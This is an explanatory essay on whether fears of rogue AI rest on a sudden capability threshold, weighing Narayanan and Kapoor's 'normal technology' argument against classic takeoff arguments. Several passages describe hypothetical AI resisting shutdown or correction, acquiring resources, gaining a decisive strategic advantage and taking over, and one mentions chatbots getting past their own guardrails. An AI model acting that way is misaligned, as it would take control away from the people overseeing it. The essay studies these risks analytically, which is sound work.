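# Does the fear of rogue AI depend on a sudden threshold? The argument and the record of AI progress

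## What "rogue AI", "threshold" and "sudden progress" mean

Rogue AI is an artificial intelligence system that pursues aims its makers did not intend and that people can no longer correct or stop. Some researchers expect AI companies to build such a system by accident, possibly within a few years, and think it could kill everyone. Other researchers think the fear is misplaced. One of their arguments is that computers have grown more capable in small steps since the 1940s and people kept control at every step, so the fear only makes sense if some future step is unlike all the earlier ones. On this view, the fear depends on a threshold premise, the claim that AI becomes uncontrollable by suddenly crossing a critical level of capability.

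The argument is hard to judge as stated because "sudden" has at least four meanings in this debate, and people switch between them. A process can be sudden in one sense and gradual in another. "Takeoff", the usual word for the passage from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond human ability, is even more confusing. A "slow" takeoff, in the best-known technical sense, could multiply the world economy several times over within about five years.

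### Rogue AI and loss of control

Officials and safety researchers mostly use the phrase "loss of control". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) defines a loss of control scenario as one where AI systems operate "outside of anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining control". The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI models, quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), has a looser definition, in which people lose the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Because of the word "reliably", a model that obeys the off switch nine times in ten would count as a loss of control under the European definition, but not under the report's as long as somebody could still shut it down.

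Rogue AI, as defined above, requires both unintended aims and a failure of correction. A system with unintended aims that its owner can still switch off is faulty but not rogue. A society could also lose control by handing so many decisions to obedient AI systems that it can no longer take them back. Bengio and colleagues call this passive loss of control, and it doesn't involve rogue AI because the systems still do what they are told.

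*Signals in the Noise* (2026), a paper on spotting control failures from public information, treats loss of control as a matter of degree. It describes the early safety literature as treating it as all or nothing, so that a sufficiently capable system either stays under human control or doesn't. The paper points to a scale from Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour. The mildest band, "deviation", covers events that do harm without national consequences. At the bottom of the scale, a chatbot that gets around one of its own guardrails technically counts as loss of control. "Bounded" loss of control means severe damage that is difficult but not impossible to contain, and "strict" loss of control is maximally severe and permanent. The scale still includes a threshold, because loss of control is either permanent or it isn't.

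In AI policy, "threshold" can also mean a risk threshold, which is a limit that a company or government sets in advance and that triggers some precaution when passed. They can set one without believing that anything abrupt happens at that point.

### The machines and the measurements

Much of the current argument concerns systems built around large language models. A language model is a neural network, a very large collection of adjustable numbers (parameters) that turn an input into an output. In the main stage of training, the network receives a stretch of text and predicts what comes next, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters slightly to make the right continuation more likely. Training repeats this step an enormous number of times. Companies then train the model further on conversations and on problems with checkable answers. Many also turn it into what is called an agent by connecting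 it to tools, such as a web browser, so that it can carry out tasks by itself.

Training compute is the total amount of arithmetic used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study for the research organisation RAND, estimate that it has grown roughly fourfold to sixfold per year for leading models since 2010.

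Compute is an input to AI systems. Researchers measure what the systems can do with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a scoring rule. MMLU, a well-known benchmark, has multiple-choice exam questions across many academic subjects. GPT-3 scored about 44 percent on it in 2020, and by 2024 several models scored over 86 percent. Benchmarks become less useful over time because scores near the maximum can't separate one model from the next, and test questions can leak into the training text. So a claim that AI progress is smooth or happens in jumps is always a claim about a particular measurement.

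Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that matches people across most cognitive tasks. There is no agreed test for it, and Sarma and colleagues list a range of definitions. OpenAI's charter uses most economically valuable work as the standard, while others require AI to match the top expert in virtually every field. One group of researchers scored models on ten domains from the psychology of human intelligence, giving GPT-4 27 percent and GPT-5 57 percent. Forecasts differ by decades depending on the definition. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047, and the median date for full automation of labour was 2116. The claim that "crossing into AGI" will be the dangerous moment is therefore unclear without a specific definition.

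Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. One proposed route to it is recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces better AI, which then does that research better. AI systems already contribute to their own development, for example by writing code. In the stronger scenario, AI automates nearly the whole research process. An intelligence explosion is very rapid growth in capability driven by recursive self-improvement.

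### Four meanings of "sudden"

**A jump off a measured trend.** Researchers call this a discontinuity, and they size it by the number of years of past progress it equals. The steamship *Great Eastern* is a good specimen. According to The Great Ocean Liners' *The Evolution of Size*, the *Great Britain* of 1845 came to 3,270 gross tons, and the *Great Eastern*, completed in 1860, came to 18,915. AI Impacts, in *Discontinuous progress in history*, estimated the jump at around 400 years of earlier progress. (AI Impacts is a research group that studies past technologies for clues about AI. It had no long record for ships in general, so it used British warships as the yardstick.)

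Yet the *Great Eastern* was not sudden in any other way. Its builders worked on it for years in full view beside the Thames, so it did not surprise passers-by. Runaway growth in ship size did not follow either. The *Kaiser Wilhelm der Grosse*, a large liner of 1897, was still smaller, at 14,349 tons.

Whether a jump counts as a discontinuity also depends on the trend one expected the data to follow. *Historic trends in ship size*, by AI Impacts, found eleven jumps in the tonnage of the Royal Navy's largest warships between 1637 and 1876, each equal to between ten and one hundred years of expected progress, if one assumes linear or exponential growth. If one instead fits a curve whose growth rate rises over time, the same data contain no jump of more than ten years.

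**Growth can be smooth but fast in calendar time.** Training compute growing fivefold per year multiplies by about ten million in ten years, and no single year need stand out from its neighbours. Anyone who kept a chart could have predicted the next point. Scott Alexander's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*, in Astral Codex Ten, compares this kind of growth to the face of Mount Everest, which is gradual and continuous, with each point barely higher than the one a millimetre away, but which you still wouldn't want to ski down.

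Growth can speed up and still follow a smooth trend. Under exponential growth, a quantity $x$ grows in proportion to its size, $dx/dt = kx$, and every doubling takes the same time. Under hyperbolic growth, it grows faster than in proportion to its size. If $dx/dt = kx^2$, for instance, each doubling takes half as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes eight years, the next three take four, two and one, and infinitely many doublings would fit within sixteen years. Physical limits would stop the growth before then, but it would follow the same equation until they did. The essay *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* calls such trends "continuous, but fast", and reserves "discontinuous" for a switch to a new mode of growth, visible as a step in either the capability of AI or its rate of change.

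**A threshold effect.** Here a small, smooth change in some underlying quantity produces a large change in the outcome. The standard example is a nuclear chain reaction, which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares use in *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, part of the online material for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. When a uranium atom splits it releases neutrons, and some of those neutrons hit other uranium atoms and split them too. The multiplication factor $k$ is the average number of neutrons in the next generation for each neutron in the present one. Start with $N_0$ neutrons, and after $n$ generations you have

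$$N = N_0 \, k^{\,n}.$$

If $k$ is 0.99, the population shrinks to about 0.00004 of its original size after 1,000 generations, and the reaction fizzles. If $k$ is 1.01, the population grows to about 21,000 times its original size over the same period. A difference of 0.02 in $k$ therefore changes the final population by a factor of nearly 500 million.

Adding a little more uranium moves $k$ smoothly from just below one to just above it, and individual neutrons behave the same way on both sides. The difference in outcome comes from repetition. After a thousand generations, the population is 0.37 times its starting size if $k$ is 0.999 and 2.7 times if $k$ is 1.001, and neither change is catastrophic. If the reaction runs indefinitely, the population dies out when $k$ is below one, but when $k$ is above one it grows until something else stops it.

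A threshold effect need not come as a surprise. *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, by Yudkowsky and Soares, describes an example from December 1942, when Enrico Fermi's team ran the first self-sustaining reactor, built of graphite and uranium under the stands of a university sports ground. Fermi ordered a control rod pulled out another twelve inches and predicted that this time the radioactivity would keep climbing instead of leveling off. The neutron multiplication factor reached 1.0006, just above the threshold of 1 at which the reaction sustains itself. Radioactivity doubled every two minutes for twenty-eight minutes, growing about 16,000-fold, before Fermi shut the reactor down as planned. Yudkowsky and Soares stress that the margin was thin, because a reactor of this type explodes if the factor is 0.65 percent higher. Fermi knew this and kept the factor well below that level.

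A threshold effect can also be slow. Near the threshold, the doubling time is roughly inversely proportional to how far $k$ exceeds one. The reaction in a pile with a $k$ of 1.000001 would take about twenty hours to double, compared with two minutes in Fermi's pile. That pile would still be above the threshold, while one at 0.999999 would be below it.

None of this shows that AI has anything like a multiplication factor. The obvious candidate is recursive self-improvement, since it is a feedback loop, and Yudkowsky and Soares note that feedback loops are a common cause of threshold effects. But Fermi could measure $k$ and calculate how the reaction would behave, and no one has an equivalent measurement for AI.

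**Surprise.** A gradual change can still surprise people who weren't looking, or who were looking at the wrong thing. Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of bacteria that double every hour in a dish. The colony is invisible to the naked eye for a day or two, then covers the dish within hours of becoming visible. If the dish is full at hour 48, it was half full at hour 47 and about one thousandth full at hour 38, with no jump or critical point along the way. A technician with a microscope would have seen the growth from the first afternoon, so this kind of suddenness depends on the observer as much as on the bacteria.

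The same can happen when the change is slow. The program AlphaGo's win over the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016 came as something of a shock, even though researchers can plot a graph afterwards showing that AI methods had been improving in the background. In *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Alexander reports Yudkowsky's general point that progress may look gradual in hindsight, once you know which metric to graph, without having looked gradual at the time. This slightly weakens the case on both sides, because the public can be shocked without the technology having leapt, and people in 2016 may not have been able to use a smooth curve drawn in 2026.

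A wrong theory can surprise people as badly as a missing measurement. The Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb test had three times the predicted yield because the designers had wrongly assumed that one of the two kinds of lithium in the fuel was inert.

Researchers use "emergent" in more than one of these senses. Bengio and colleagues define emergent capabilities by surprise, as ones that arise unexpectedly in training and are hard to predict. Other researchers call a skill emergent when it appears absent in smaller models and present in larger ones, which is a claim about the shape of the curve relating performance to model size.

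### Takeoff, and the trouble with "slow"

In the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom sorted takeoffs by how long AI takes to go from human level to superintelligence. A fast takeoff takes minutes to days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, proposed a different test in 2018, based on economic output. A takeoff is slow if the world economy completes a four-year doubling before its first one-year doubling begins. Likewise, an eight-year doubling should come before the first two-year doubling, and so on. An economy that doubles in four years grows at about 19 percent a year, while one growing at an ordinary 3 percent takes about 23 years to double. Christiano's slow takeoff therefore includes a period of growth several times faster than normal, followed by even faster growth.

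The test is about the order of events, and it gives some odd results when applied to the past. Daniel Kokotajlo, working with AI Impacts, checked it against historical estimates of world output and found two apparent cases of growth faster than "slow". In one, output doubled in a thousand years, between 4000 and 3000 BC. Even a change that gradual doesn't count as slow, because output had never before doubled in as few as four thousand years. The other case came between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the beginning of agriculture, where the records are very thin.

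Meanwhile, some very quick changes pass. The post *A slow takeoff might still look fast* supposes that AI can substitute perfectly for human workers, so that total output is simply human output plus AI output, and that AI output triples every year. Holding human output fixed at 1 gives these numbers:

| Year | AI output | Total output | Growth over the year before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 1.01 | |
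| 1 | 0.04 | 1.04 | 2% |
| 2 | 0.11 | 1.11 | 7% |
| 3 | 0.33 | 1.33 | 20% |
| 4 | 1 | 2 | 50% |
| 5 | 3 | 4 | 100% |

The first one-year doubling runs from year 4 to year 5. Over the four years before that, total output grows from 1.01 to 2, just short of doubling, and any normal growth in human output would complete the doubling. So this counts as a slow takeoff, even though AI goes from a negligible share of the world economy in year 1 to producing three times as much as all of humanity in year 5.

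Bostrom's and Christiano's definitions can also disagree in the other direction. Sarma and colleagues point out that capabilities might advance rapidly inside a laboratory before anyone deploys them. This would be a fast takeoff by Bostrom's definition, even though economic statistics would not change.

The word "slow" has drawn understandable complaints, including a post on the forum LessWrong titled *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"*. Its author had long assumed that a slow takeoff was one that takes more calendar time, and worried that policymakers would assume the same. Christiano's followers mostly use the term to mean a smooth takeoff, which may well arrive earlier than a sharp one. If AI becomes useful gradually, each generation helps to build the next. In a sharp takeoff, AI contributes little to AI research until near the end, so humans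 have to do most of the work at human speed.

A toy calculation shows how large this effect could be. Suppose that reaching AGI would take twenty years of research at today's pace. If help from AI doubles the pace every five years, the same work takes a little under ten years. These numbers are invented, and real research has bottlenecks that more labour won't fix, but AGI still arrives sooner whenever weaker AI speeds up the work.

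The post suggested "smooth" and "sharp", or "soft" and "hard", as replacements. Some people disliked "smooth" because it sounds pleasant. Another objection was that the terms should describe the time between the first transformatively useful AI and the first broadly superhuman one, which can be short even if progress never jumps. One reply gave an example in which superintelligence needs $10^{34}$ operations of training compute and the first transformative AI needs $3 \times 10^{33}$. At the growth rates that Sarma and colleagues report, computing power would cover the difference in under a year, even if it had grown steadily for decades before that.

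Another commenter remembered people recommending Christiano's view as the sensible, moderate one, although it amounted to the industrial revolution happening a hundred times faster, or in eighteen months if the original took 150 years. Someone else thought Christiano had more like five to ten years in mind. Tom Davidson, whose takeoff model Alexander was reviewing in the Everest piece, predicts that AI will go from being able to do 20 percent of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them in about three years, and become significantly superhuman within a year after that. Alexander had called this kind of change a slow takeoff, and reports that Davidson considers the name a misnomer.

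Probably the best suggestion in the thread was to replace the adjectives with a starting point, an end point and a number. Ajeya Cotra does something close to this in *Not all short timelines are created equal*, written for the blog Planned Obsolescence. She asks how many years of progress in physical technology (batteries, materials, robotics, spacecraft), at the old human pace, will happen in each calendar year once AI can do all the intellectual work of the scientists in those fields.

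On the classic fast view, centuries' worth of progress happens within months, after a burst of software improvement that is hardly visible from outside. On the "slow" view, the feedback loop has to include factories and machines as well as software, so there are visible signs beforehand, but the world still becomes unrecognisable within years. Cotra suspects that most sceptics hold a third view, on which automated science makes research modestly faster, or merely keeps it from slowing down, and no takeoff happens. Someone who holds this view can expect AGI in 2028 without being especially worried about it.

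## The argument that rogue AI depends on a threshold

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton University, make the fullest version of this argument in *AI Snake Oil* (2024). They write that fears of uncontrollable AI rest on "a binary notion of AI that crosses some critical threshold", whether of autonomy or of superhuman intelligence. They think the history of AI contradicts this notion, because AI has become more flexible and capable one step at a time. They see every reason to expect this pattern to continue, so they think people can learn from history instead of speculating about the future.

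The book's title makes the two sound more dismissive of AI than they are. The snake oil is mostly software sold as able to predict how people will behave, such as hiring tools that rate an applicant's warmth from a thirty-second video. The two are excited about generative AI and use chatbots in their own research. They argue that AI will become powerful in a way that people can keep up with.

### The ladder of generality

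Narayanan and Kapoor picture the history of computing as a ladder. They define the ladder most precisely in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. Each rung reduces the effort needed to get a computer to do a new task and increases the number of tasks a given amount of effort will cover.

Take a spam filter as an example. On the bottom rung, special-purpose hardware, you would have to design and build a machine that only sorts mail, much as the first tabulating machines only counted census returns. Programmable computers let you use one machine for many jobs, although on the early ones you set up each job by moving cables and switches. Stored-program computers keep the instructions in memory, so you can change the job just by loading different software. But you still have to think up the rules for what counts as spam, and spammers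 will find ways around them.

With machine learning, the fourth rung, you don't have to write the rules. You collect several thousand emails, mark each one as spam or not, and choose some features to count, such as exclamation marks or the word "free". An algorithm then works out how much weight to give each feature. Deep learning uses neural networks with many layers, which find useful features by themselves but typically need many more marked examples. Pretrained models need fewer, because somebody else has already trained the network on a huge amount of general text and you only have to adjust it with a few hundred emails of your own. With an instruction-following model, the seventh rung, you paste in the email and ask whether it's spam.

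The ladder is good evidence that today's AI grew out of earlier work. In *Start reading the AI Snake Oil book online*, a summary on their newsletter AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor say that recent advances can seem sudden but build on seven decades of improvements.

The record of AI progress is much weaker evidence about how big the next step will be, or how soon it will come. There is no common scale for these steps, so nobody can say whether the gap between the fifth and sixth is larger than the gap between the second and third. The timing isn't very reassuring either. Census tabulators date from 1890 and stored-program computers from the late 1940s. Deep learning took over image recognition after 2012, pretrained language models spread from about 2018, and instruction-following chatbots reached a mass audience in late 2022. The last three steps therefore came within roughly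 ten years of each other. These dates are too loose to establish a trend, since researchers were already experimenting with machine learning in the 1950s and most of the steps could be dated differently. But step-by-step progress is as consistent with steps that come faster and faster as with evenly spaced ones.

Understanding AI's *Six principles for thinking about AI risk*, by the journalist Timothy Lee, quotes at length from Narayanan and Kapoor's chapter on existential risk. They write there that they don't know whether any current innovation will lead to another rung of the ladder, or how many rungs are left. They also write that "we're not very high up on the ladder yet". These statements are hard to reconcile, because you can't tell that you are near the bottom of a ladder without some idea of how long it is. Presumably they mean that the AI of 2024 still lacked many human abilities.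 That was true, but it's a judgement about AI at the time and doesn't follow from the ladder metaphor.

The ladder also describes methods, and a better method doesn't always make it easier to build something useful. The *Normal Technology* essay gives the example of AlphaZero, a program that taught itself to play chess better than any human by playing against itself for a few hours. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which better driving brought in better data, which then improved the driving. But that loop took over two decades because safety limited how fast each round could expand on the one before.

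### Compilers and the automation of programming

One reason to expect a critical point is recursive self-improvement, since a company with an AI as good as a human researcher could run thousands of copies of it. Narayanan and Kapoor don't deny that this could happen, but they say programmers have always automated their own work.

Lee describes AI that turns English into code as one more step in the automation of software work. The first programmers wrote binary code by hand, which was slow and produced many errors. Then people wrote compilers, programs that translate a more readable language such as Fortran or COBOL into binary code. Later tools automated more of the work. For example, setting up a new server used to take hours, and cloud computing services reduced it to a few clicks. Narayanan and Kapoor add that AI could not have reached its present state without this earlier automation.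 Lee also gives the example of Meta, which used its older Llama models to generate training data for Llama 3.1.

People have used better software to write better software for about seventy years without an explosion. One likely reason is that each tool sped up only part of the job. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), a lecture to machine learning researchers published in AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan estimates that writing and debugging code was only roughly a third of software engineering to begin with. The rest was deciding what to build, then testing, integrating and maintaining it. If a tool did the coding instantly, the whole job would go 1.5 times faster, which is the most that faster coding alone could achieve.

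The precedent is limited because people were still doing the other two thirds of the work. A compiler doesn't come up with ideas for a better compiler. We can't infer what happens above a threshold from the lack of an explosion so far, just as we couldn't for a nuclear pile that was still below its threshold. The record of compilers would be a much better guide to the future if AI were only going to automate the same kind of work that compilers did.

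Lee forecasts "smooth acceleration". He thinks the process will be so automated by the time anyone builds AGI that AGI may not have much left to speed up. This is a reasonable argument against a jump at the moment of AGI, but it doesn't show that progress will be slow, because the acceleration would have happened earlier.

### The argument in four premises

Written out, the argument looks something like this:

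1. People would lose control of AI only if AI suddenly crossed a critical level of capability.
2. Computing and AI have so far advanced step by step.
3. Future progress will resemble that record.
4. Gradual progress gives people time to adapt and keep control.

Therefore, the fear of rogue AI is poorly founded.

Narayanan and Kapoor don't lay the argument out this way. They describe claims of out-of-control AI as resting on "a series of flawed premises", so the threshold isn't the only premise they dispute. They also argue that people working with AI will be at least as capable as an AI acting alone, and that defenders can use the same tools as attackers. Both of these arguments could hold even if the one about the threshold failed.

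Premises 1 and 4 are nearly the same claim. If people can lose control only through a sudden crossing, then they keep control without one. Premise 4 adds a reason, that people will have had time to adapt. Anyone who doubts that gradual progress keeps people in control must therefore also doubt premise 1, and no amount of historical evidence for premises 2 and 3 will establish the conclusion.

Premise 1 can also be read in two ways. In the book, it is a claim about worried people, that their fears rest on a binary notion of AI. Even if that is true of most of them, AI might still be able to escape control without a threshold. Disproving the threshold would then show that they reasoned badly, but the danger would remain. The conclusion follows only if premise 1 is read as a claim about how control could be lost.

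The critics didn't invent the threshold, though, as Yudkowsky and Soares's comparison with a nuclear reactor shows. Testing premise 1 means checking which arguments for danger fail without the jump. Incidents in which fairly ordinary AI systems resist correction would also count against the premise, since those systems would be well short of any critical level.

Premise 2 is the most directly testable against history. The evidence includes catalogues of jumps in past technologies, like the one AI Impacts compiled, records of AI performance in particular games and tasks, and research on skills that seem to appear abruptly as language models grow. A few jumps wouldn't refute the premise, since shipping developed gradually overall despite the *Great Eastern*. A bigger problem is that the argument works only if "step by step" rules out the kind of suddenness that premise 1 requires. The ladder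 shows that new methods build on old ones, but that is compatible with a threshold effect, as Fermi's reactor showed.

Whether to accept premise 3 depends largely on who has the burden of proof. Paul Ohm, a legal scholar who reviewed the book and the later essays for Jotwell in June 2026, places it on those who say that the coming decades of AI will be unlike any earlier technology. He allows that they might be right but doesn't expect them to be. This is a sensible starting point when there is little other evidence. It matters less once researchers can measure whether AI progress is speeding up, and it doesn't determine how much risk is acceptable. Someone who gives a break with history a one in ten chance hasn't met the burden of proof but still has good reason to prepare for it.

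Lee also recognizes that a record of smooth progress doesn't guarantee a safe future, because smooth growth can be very fast, as it was with COVID in early 2020. Lee answers that AI needs data as well as computing power, and that one kind of data can't replace another. Text about French literature won't help an AI design rockets, and a lot of practical knowledge only comes from slow and expensive experience in the real world. This may be right, but it's an extra premise. The argument needs progress to be slow as well as continuous, and the ladder only supports the claim that it's continuous.

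Premise 4 depends on how fast people and institutions react, and on whether they use the time they get. In his lecture, Narayanan describes how his team tested models that three leading companies had released over about two years, scoring them on accuracy and reliability. Reliability included whether an agent succeeds at the same task every time and whether it can detect its own failures. Accuracy rose sharply over the period, while reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points. Narayanan takes this as a reason why businesses will be slow to hand work over to AI. It could equally be a reason to worry, because an agent that fails unpredictably is harder to control if somebody deploys it anyway.

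### From the ladder to "normal technology"

The argument changed after the book came out. The April 2025 essay still rejects a fast takeoff and uses the ladder, but it also says that sudden improvements in AI methods are "certainly possible". It argues that these wouldn't lead directly to sudden economic effects, because businesses have to build products and then reorganise around them, which took decades with electricity. In this version, the gradual part is mostly the adoption of AI, and its capabilities can improve suddenly. Readers can easily miss this change. Ohm, for example, describes the ladder as a metaphor for slow, messy change across society, but the essay uses it for progress in methods.

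In *AGI is not a milestone*, published the following month in AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that no capability threshold will lead to sudden impacts. They think AGI would be neither impossible to miss nor immediate in its effects, unlike the first atomic bomb, to which many people compare it. They imagine a more competent version of o3, an OpenAI model that had learned to search the web and run code while working on a problem. It would be superhuman at chess because it could download a chess program. It would arguably meet some definitions of AGI but still fail badly at many real jobs. A company could announce that it had built AGI without anyone needing to do anything differently right away.

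They then reject the idea of a critical point at which "it becomes infeasible for humanity to remain in control". They argue that capability is a property of the AI system, while power depends on what people allow it to do. If that's correct, no level of capability is enough by itself to take control away from people.

This argument is stronger than the one from history, and it would still hold if AI became vastly more capable overnight. But it relies on people continuing to withhold power from very capable systems, and smooth progress in the past can't guarantee that they will.

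The case against AGI as a milestone also leaves room for a threshold somewhere else. Most of it concerns the term "AGI", which has twenty or more competing definitions, and a vague term doesn't rule out abrupt change. The essay points out that a company might reach AGI while far from recursive self-improvement, or the other way round. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that self-improvement would accelerate out of control, but they say they could be wrong and that it might bring "some discontinuities in impact". They want early warning systems for it, which is a sensible precaution.

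In September 2025 Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor renamed their newsletter from AI Snake Oil to AI as Normal Technology and published a guide there to their position. They planned to turn one of their projects, which compares AI agents on benchmarks, into a system that reports when agents cross capability thresholds for transformative effects in particular fields. They call these thresholds necessary for impact but not always sufficient. So they accept that some thresholds are worth watching, and deny only that crossing one guarantees a transformation.

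The guide also separates their economic argument from their safety argument. The economic argument is that better capabilities won't remove the barriers to adoption. The safety argument is that people can keep AI under control even if its aims are wrong, and that this doesn't look particularly hard. They say the two hardly overlap, and that you can accept one without the other. This matters a lot for the threshold argument, which used a history of gradual progress to support a conclusion about safety. In the newer version, that conclusion depends mostly on the claim about control.

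### The condition in the 2026 lecture

Narayanan opened his July 2026 lecture at the International Conference on Machine Learning in Seoul by claiming that the normal technology framework is correct and useful "unless and until there is some future discontinuity", for instance through recursive self-improvement.

On its face, this makes premise 3 conditional. In 2024, people were supposed to be able to rely on the past instead of speculating about the future. Now the past is a good guide if no discontinuity comes, and we can't learn from the past whether one will. Anyone who wants to use the framework for the next ten years also needs a forecast about self-improvement.

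It also seems to conflict with the September 2025 guide, which says that the thesis holds even if AI starts improving itself. The two can be partly reconciled. After stating the condition, Narayanan argues that self-improvement probably wouldn't overturn the framework, because many of the limits on AI lie outside the laboratory. For example, a new medical treatment may need 10 to 15 years of clinical trials, however clever its designer is. On this reading, he names the most likely way for the framework to fail and then explains why he doesn't expect it to. But his defence now depends on an argument about bottlenecks, which the history of compilers and neural networks does little to support.

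In making this concession, Narayanan doesn't say that a discontinuity is likely, or that one would make people lose control. He treats recursive self-improvement, humanlike AI, economically transformative AI and superintelligence as four separate things, none of which implies any of the others. He compares them to the islands of Hawaii, which can share one name from a distance but need separate names up close. Most of the lecture is about jobs. On control, he argues that people equipped with AI can stay ahead of AI acting alone, though he allows that this might become impossible in some distant future.

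It isn't clear what would trigger the condition. Narayanan points out that "recursive self-improvement" could mean an AI that tries thousands of small adjustments to its own design and keeps the ones that work, which he regards as an old technique under a new name. That wouldn't be much of a discontinuity. The term could also mean an AI that replaces the creativity of every AI researcher in the world, which surely would be one. He doesn't say where between these two the framework would stop applying.

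The framework could also fail if progress never jumps but is too fast, a possibility the condition leaves out. Tom Davidson's forecast of a takeoff within a few years would be an example. Narayanan expects the reorganisation of work around AI to take decades. He would reply that being able to do a job in principle is very different from doing it in a hospital or a law firm. If he's wrong about how long that difference lasts, the trouble could arrive without a sudden jump in progress.

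## Whether the case for danger needs a sudden jump

The early arguments for danger relied on a sudden jump, so the critics' first premise describes them fairly. From the 1960s until about 2014, the best-known writers on losing control of AI pictured one machine that improves very quickly and surpasses everyone else. Most of the more recent arguments don't rely on a jump, and the idea's former main defender is among those who have dropped it.

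### One machine, far ahead

I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had worked on codebreaking with Alan Turing, made the classic argument for a sudden jump in 1965. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest person in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need ever make, provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

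The danger arises only if that proviso fails. When an early aeroplane crashed, engineers could usually work out why and build a better one. If the first ultraintelligent machine isn't docile, nobody can build a corrected second one, because the first already far surpasses human designers. Good gives no timescale for this, though, and the passage comes from a discussion of how valuable such machines would be.

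In late 2008, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000, debated the economist Robin Hanson on the blog Overcoming Bias. Yudkowsky expected that once an AI could improve its own design, it would become far smarter than anything else around within weeks or even hours, inside a single project. Hanson expected many groups to build AI in pieces and trade them, so that growth would spread across the economy.

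Hanson also thought change could be fast. He had argued earlier that year that if the next economic revolution resembled the last two, the world economy could start doubling every month or faster. He and Yudkowsky disagreed mostly about whether one project could take off alone. Yudkowsky's later paper, *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, still gave "local versus distributed" explosions their own section. The distinction matters because in a burst of growth across the whole world, any one machine would still have opponents.

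Bostrom's *Superintelligence* explained how a fast transition from human-level AI to superintelligence could produce a single winner. Suppose the leading project is six months ahead of the next one. If the transition takes a week, the leader finishes before anyone else starts. If it takes ten years, the runner-up is also in transition for nearly all of that time, and other projects probably are too. Bostrom called a large enough lead a decisive strategic advantage, meaning that whoever holds it, possibly the AI itself, could take over the world.

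*From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden and colleagues, 2023), a history of the field, reduces the case for danger, up to and including Bostrom's book, to two premises. The first is that progress will be discontinuous and will produce a single goal-directed superintelligence able to dominate the rest of the world. The second is that almost any goal such an AI might have would lead to catastrophe. This second premise rests on what Bostrom called instrumental convergence. Whatever an AI is trying to achieve, it will usually do better with more resources and with nobody able to switch it off. In Bostrom's example, an AI whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible turns the Earth and everyone on it into a paperclip factory.

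A sudden jump in capability would give an AI the opportunity to act on the motives that instrumental convergence predicts. If progress is gradual, somebody will probably build a mediocre paperclip maximiser first, and its owners will switch it off after it tries to seize a second factory and fails. After a jump, nobody would have seen a weak version misbehave, and no rival system would be strong enough to stop the powerful one.

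AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* makes a similar connection. It lists several outcomes that people associate with a discontinuity and says two arguably require a large one: one party gaining a decisive strategic advantage, and a single deployment of AI that matters more than all the others. The less likely you think a large jump is, the less reason you have to plan for either.

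### Garfinkel's critique

In *On classic arguments for AI discontinuities* (2020), Ben Garfinkel, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, argued that the classic arguments combined two different jumps. One is the "sudden emergence" of AGI. The other is an "explosive aftermath", in which AGI's capabilities are suddenly transformed once it exists. Either could happen without the other, and Garfinkel considered sudden emergence less likely.

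The two jumps also add to the danger in different ways. Sudden emergence would leave people with no experience of slightly weaker systems, while an explosive aftermath would leave them no time to use whatever experience they had. If AGI emerges over twenty years and then explodes in a month, researchers will have spent two decades studying somewhat dangerous systems before the explosion. That's still alarming, but it's a much better position than the one Yudkowsky described in 2008.

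Garfinkel also questioned the second premise, using an analogy with aeroplane windows. If a plane has 100 windows that could each be open or closed in flight, there are about $10^{30}$ combinations, and only one has every window closed. That doesn't make it almost certain that a plane will fly with a window open, because designers don't choose combinations at random. Likewise, even if most possible goals would make an AI dangerous, the goals people actually build into AI may not.

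Gradual progress strengthens this objection. Burden and colleagues write that people would probably have time to notice moderately capable systems behaving badly and to design later ones differently. Garfinkel adds that understanding what an operator wants is part of being capable, so it may be hard to build a very capable system that badly misreads its instructions.

On its own, the last point seems weaker to me than it does alongside the others, because a system can understand what its operator wants without pursuing it.

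Designers can also only select against faults they can see, and a hidden goal may not be as obvious as an open window.

Garfinkel went through Bostrom's argument at length in an interview, *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris, 2020). The interview discusses the "brain in a box", a nickname for a lone superintelligence that appears in a world otherwise much like today's.

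Burden and colleagues accept that the record of past technologies makes discontinuity unlikely unless AI is special. They still conclude that this doesn't substantially weaken the original argument, because others have since described catastrophes that don't require a jump. That is a little generous to the original argument, which, as they state it, has discontinuity as its first premise and fails without it. The catastrophes without a jump belong to a newer argument with the same conclusion, whose premises have to be defended separately.

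### Carlsmith's five conditions

Joseph Carlsmith made the most careful argument of the newer kind in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), which he wrote for the foundation Open Philanthropy. The paper is about AI systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research or military strategy. These systems also make and carry out plans, and they understand the world well enough to predict what power would let them do.

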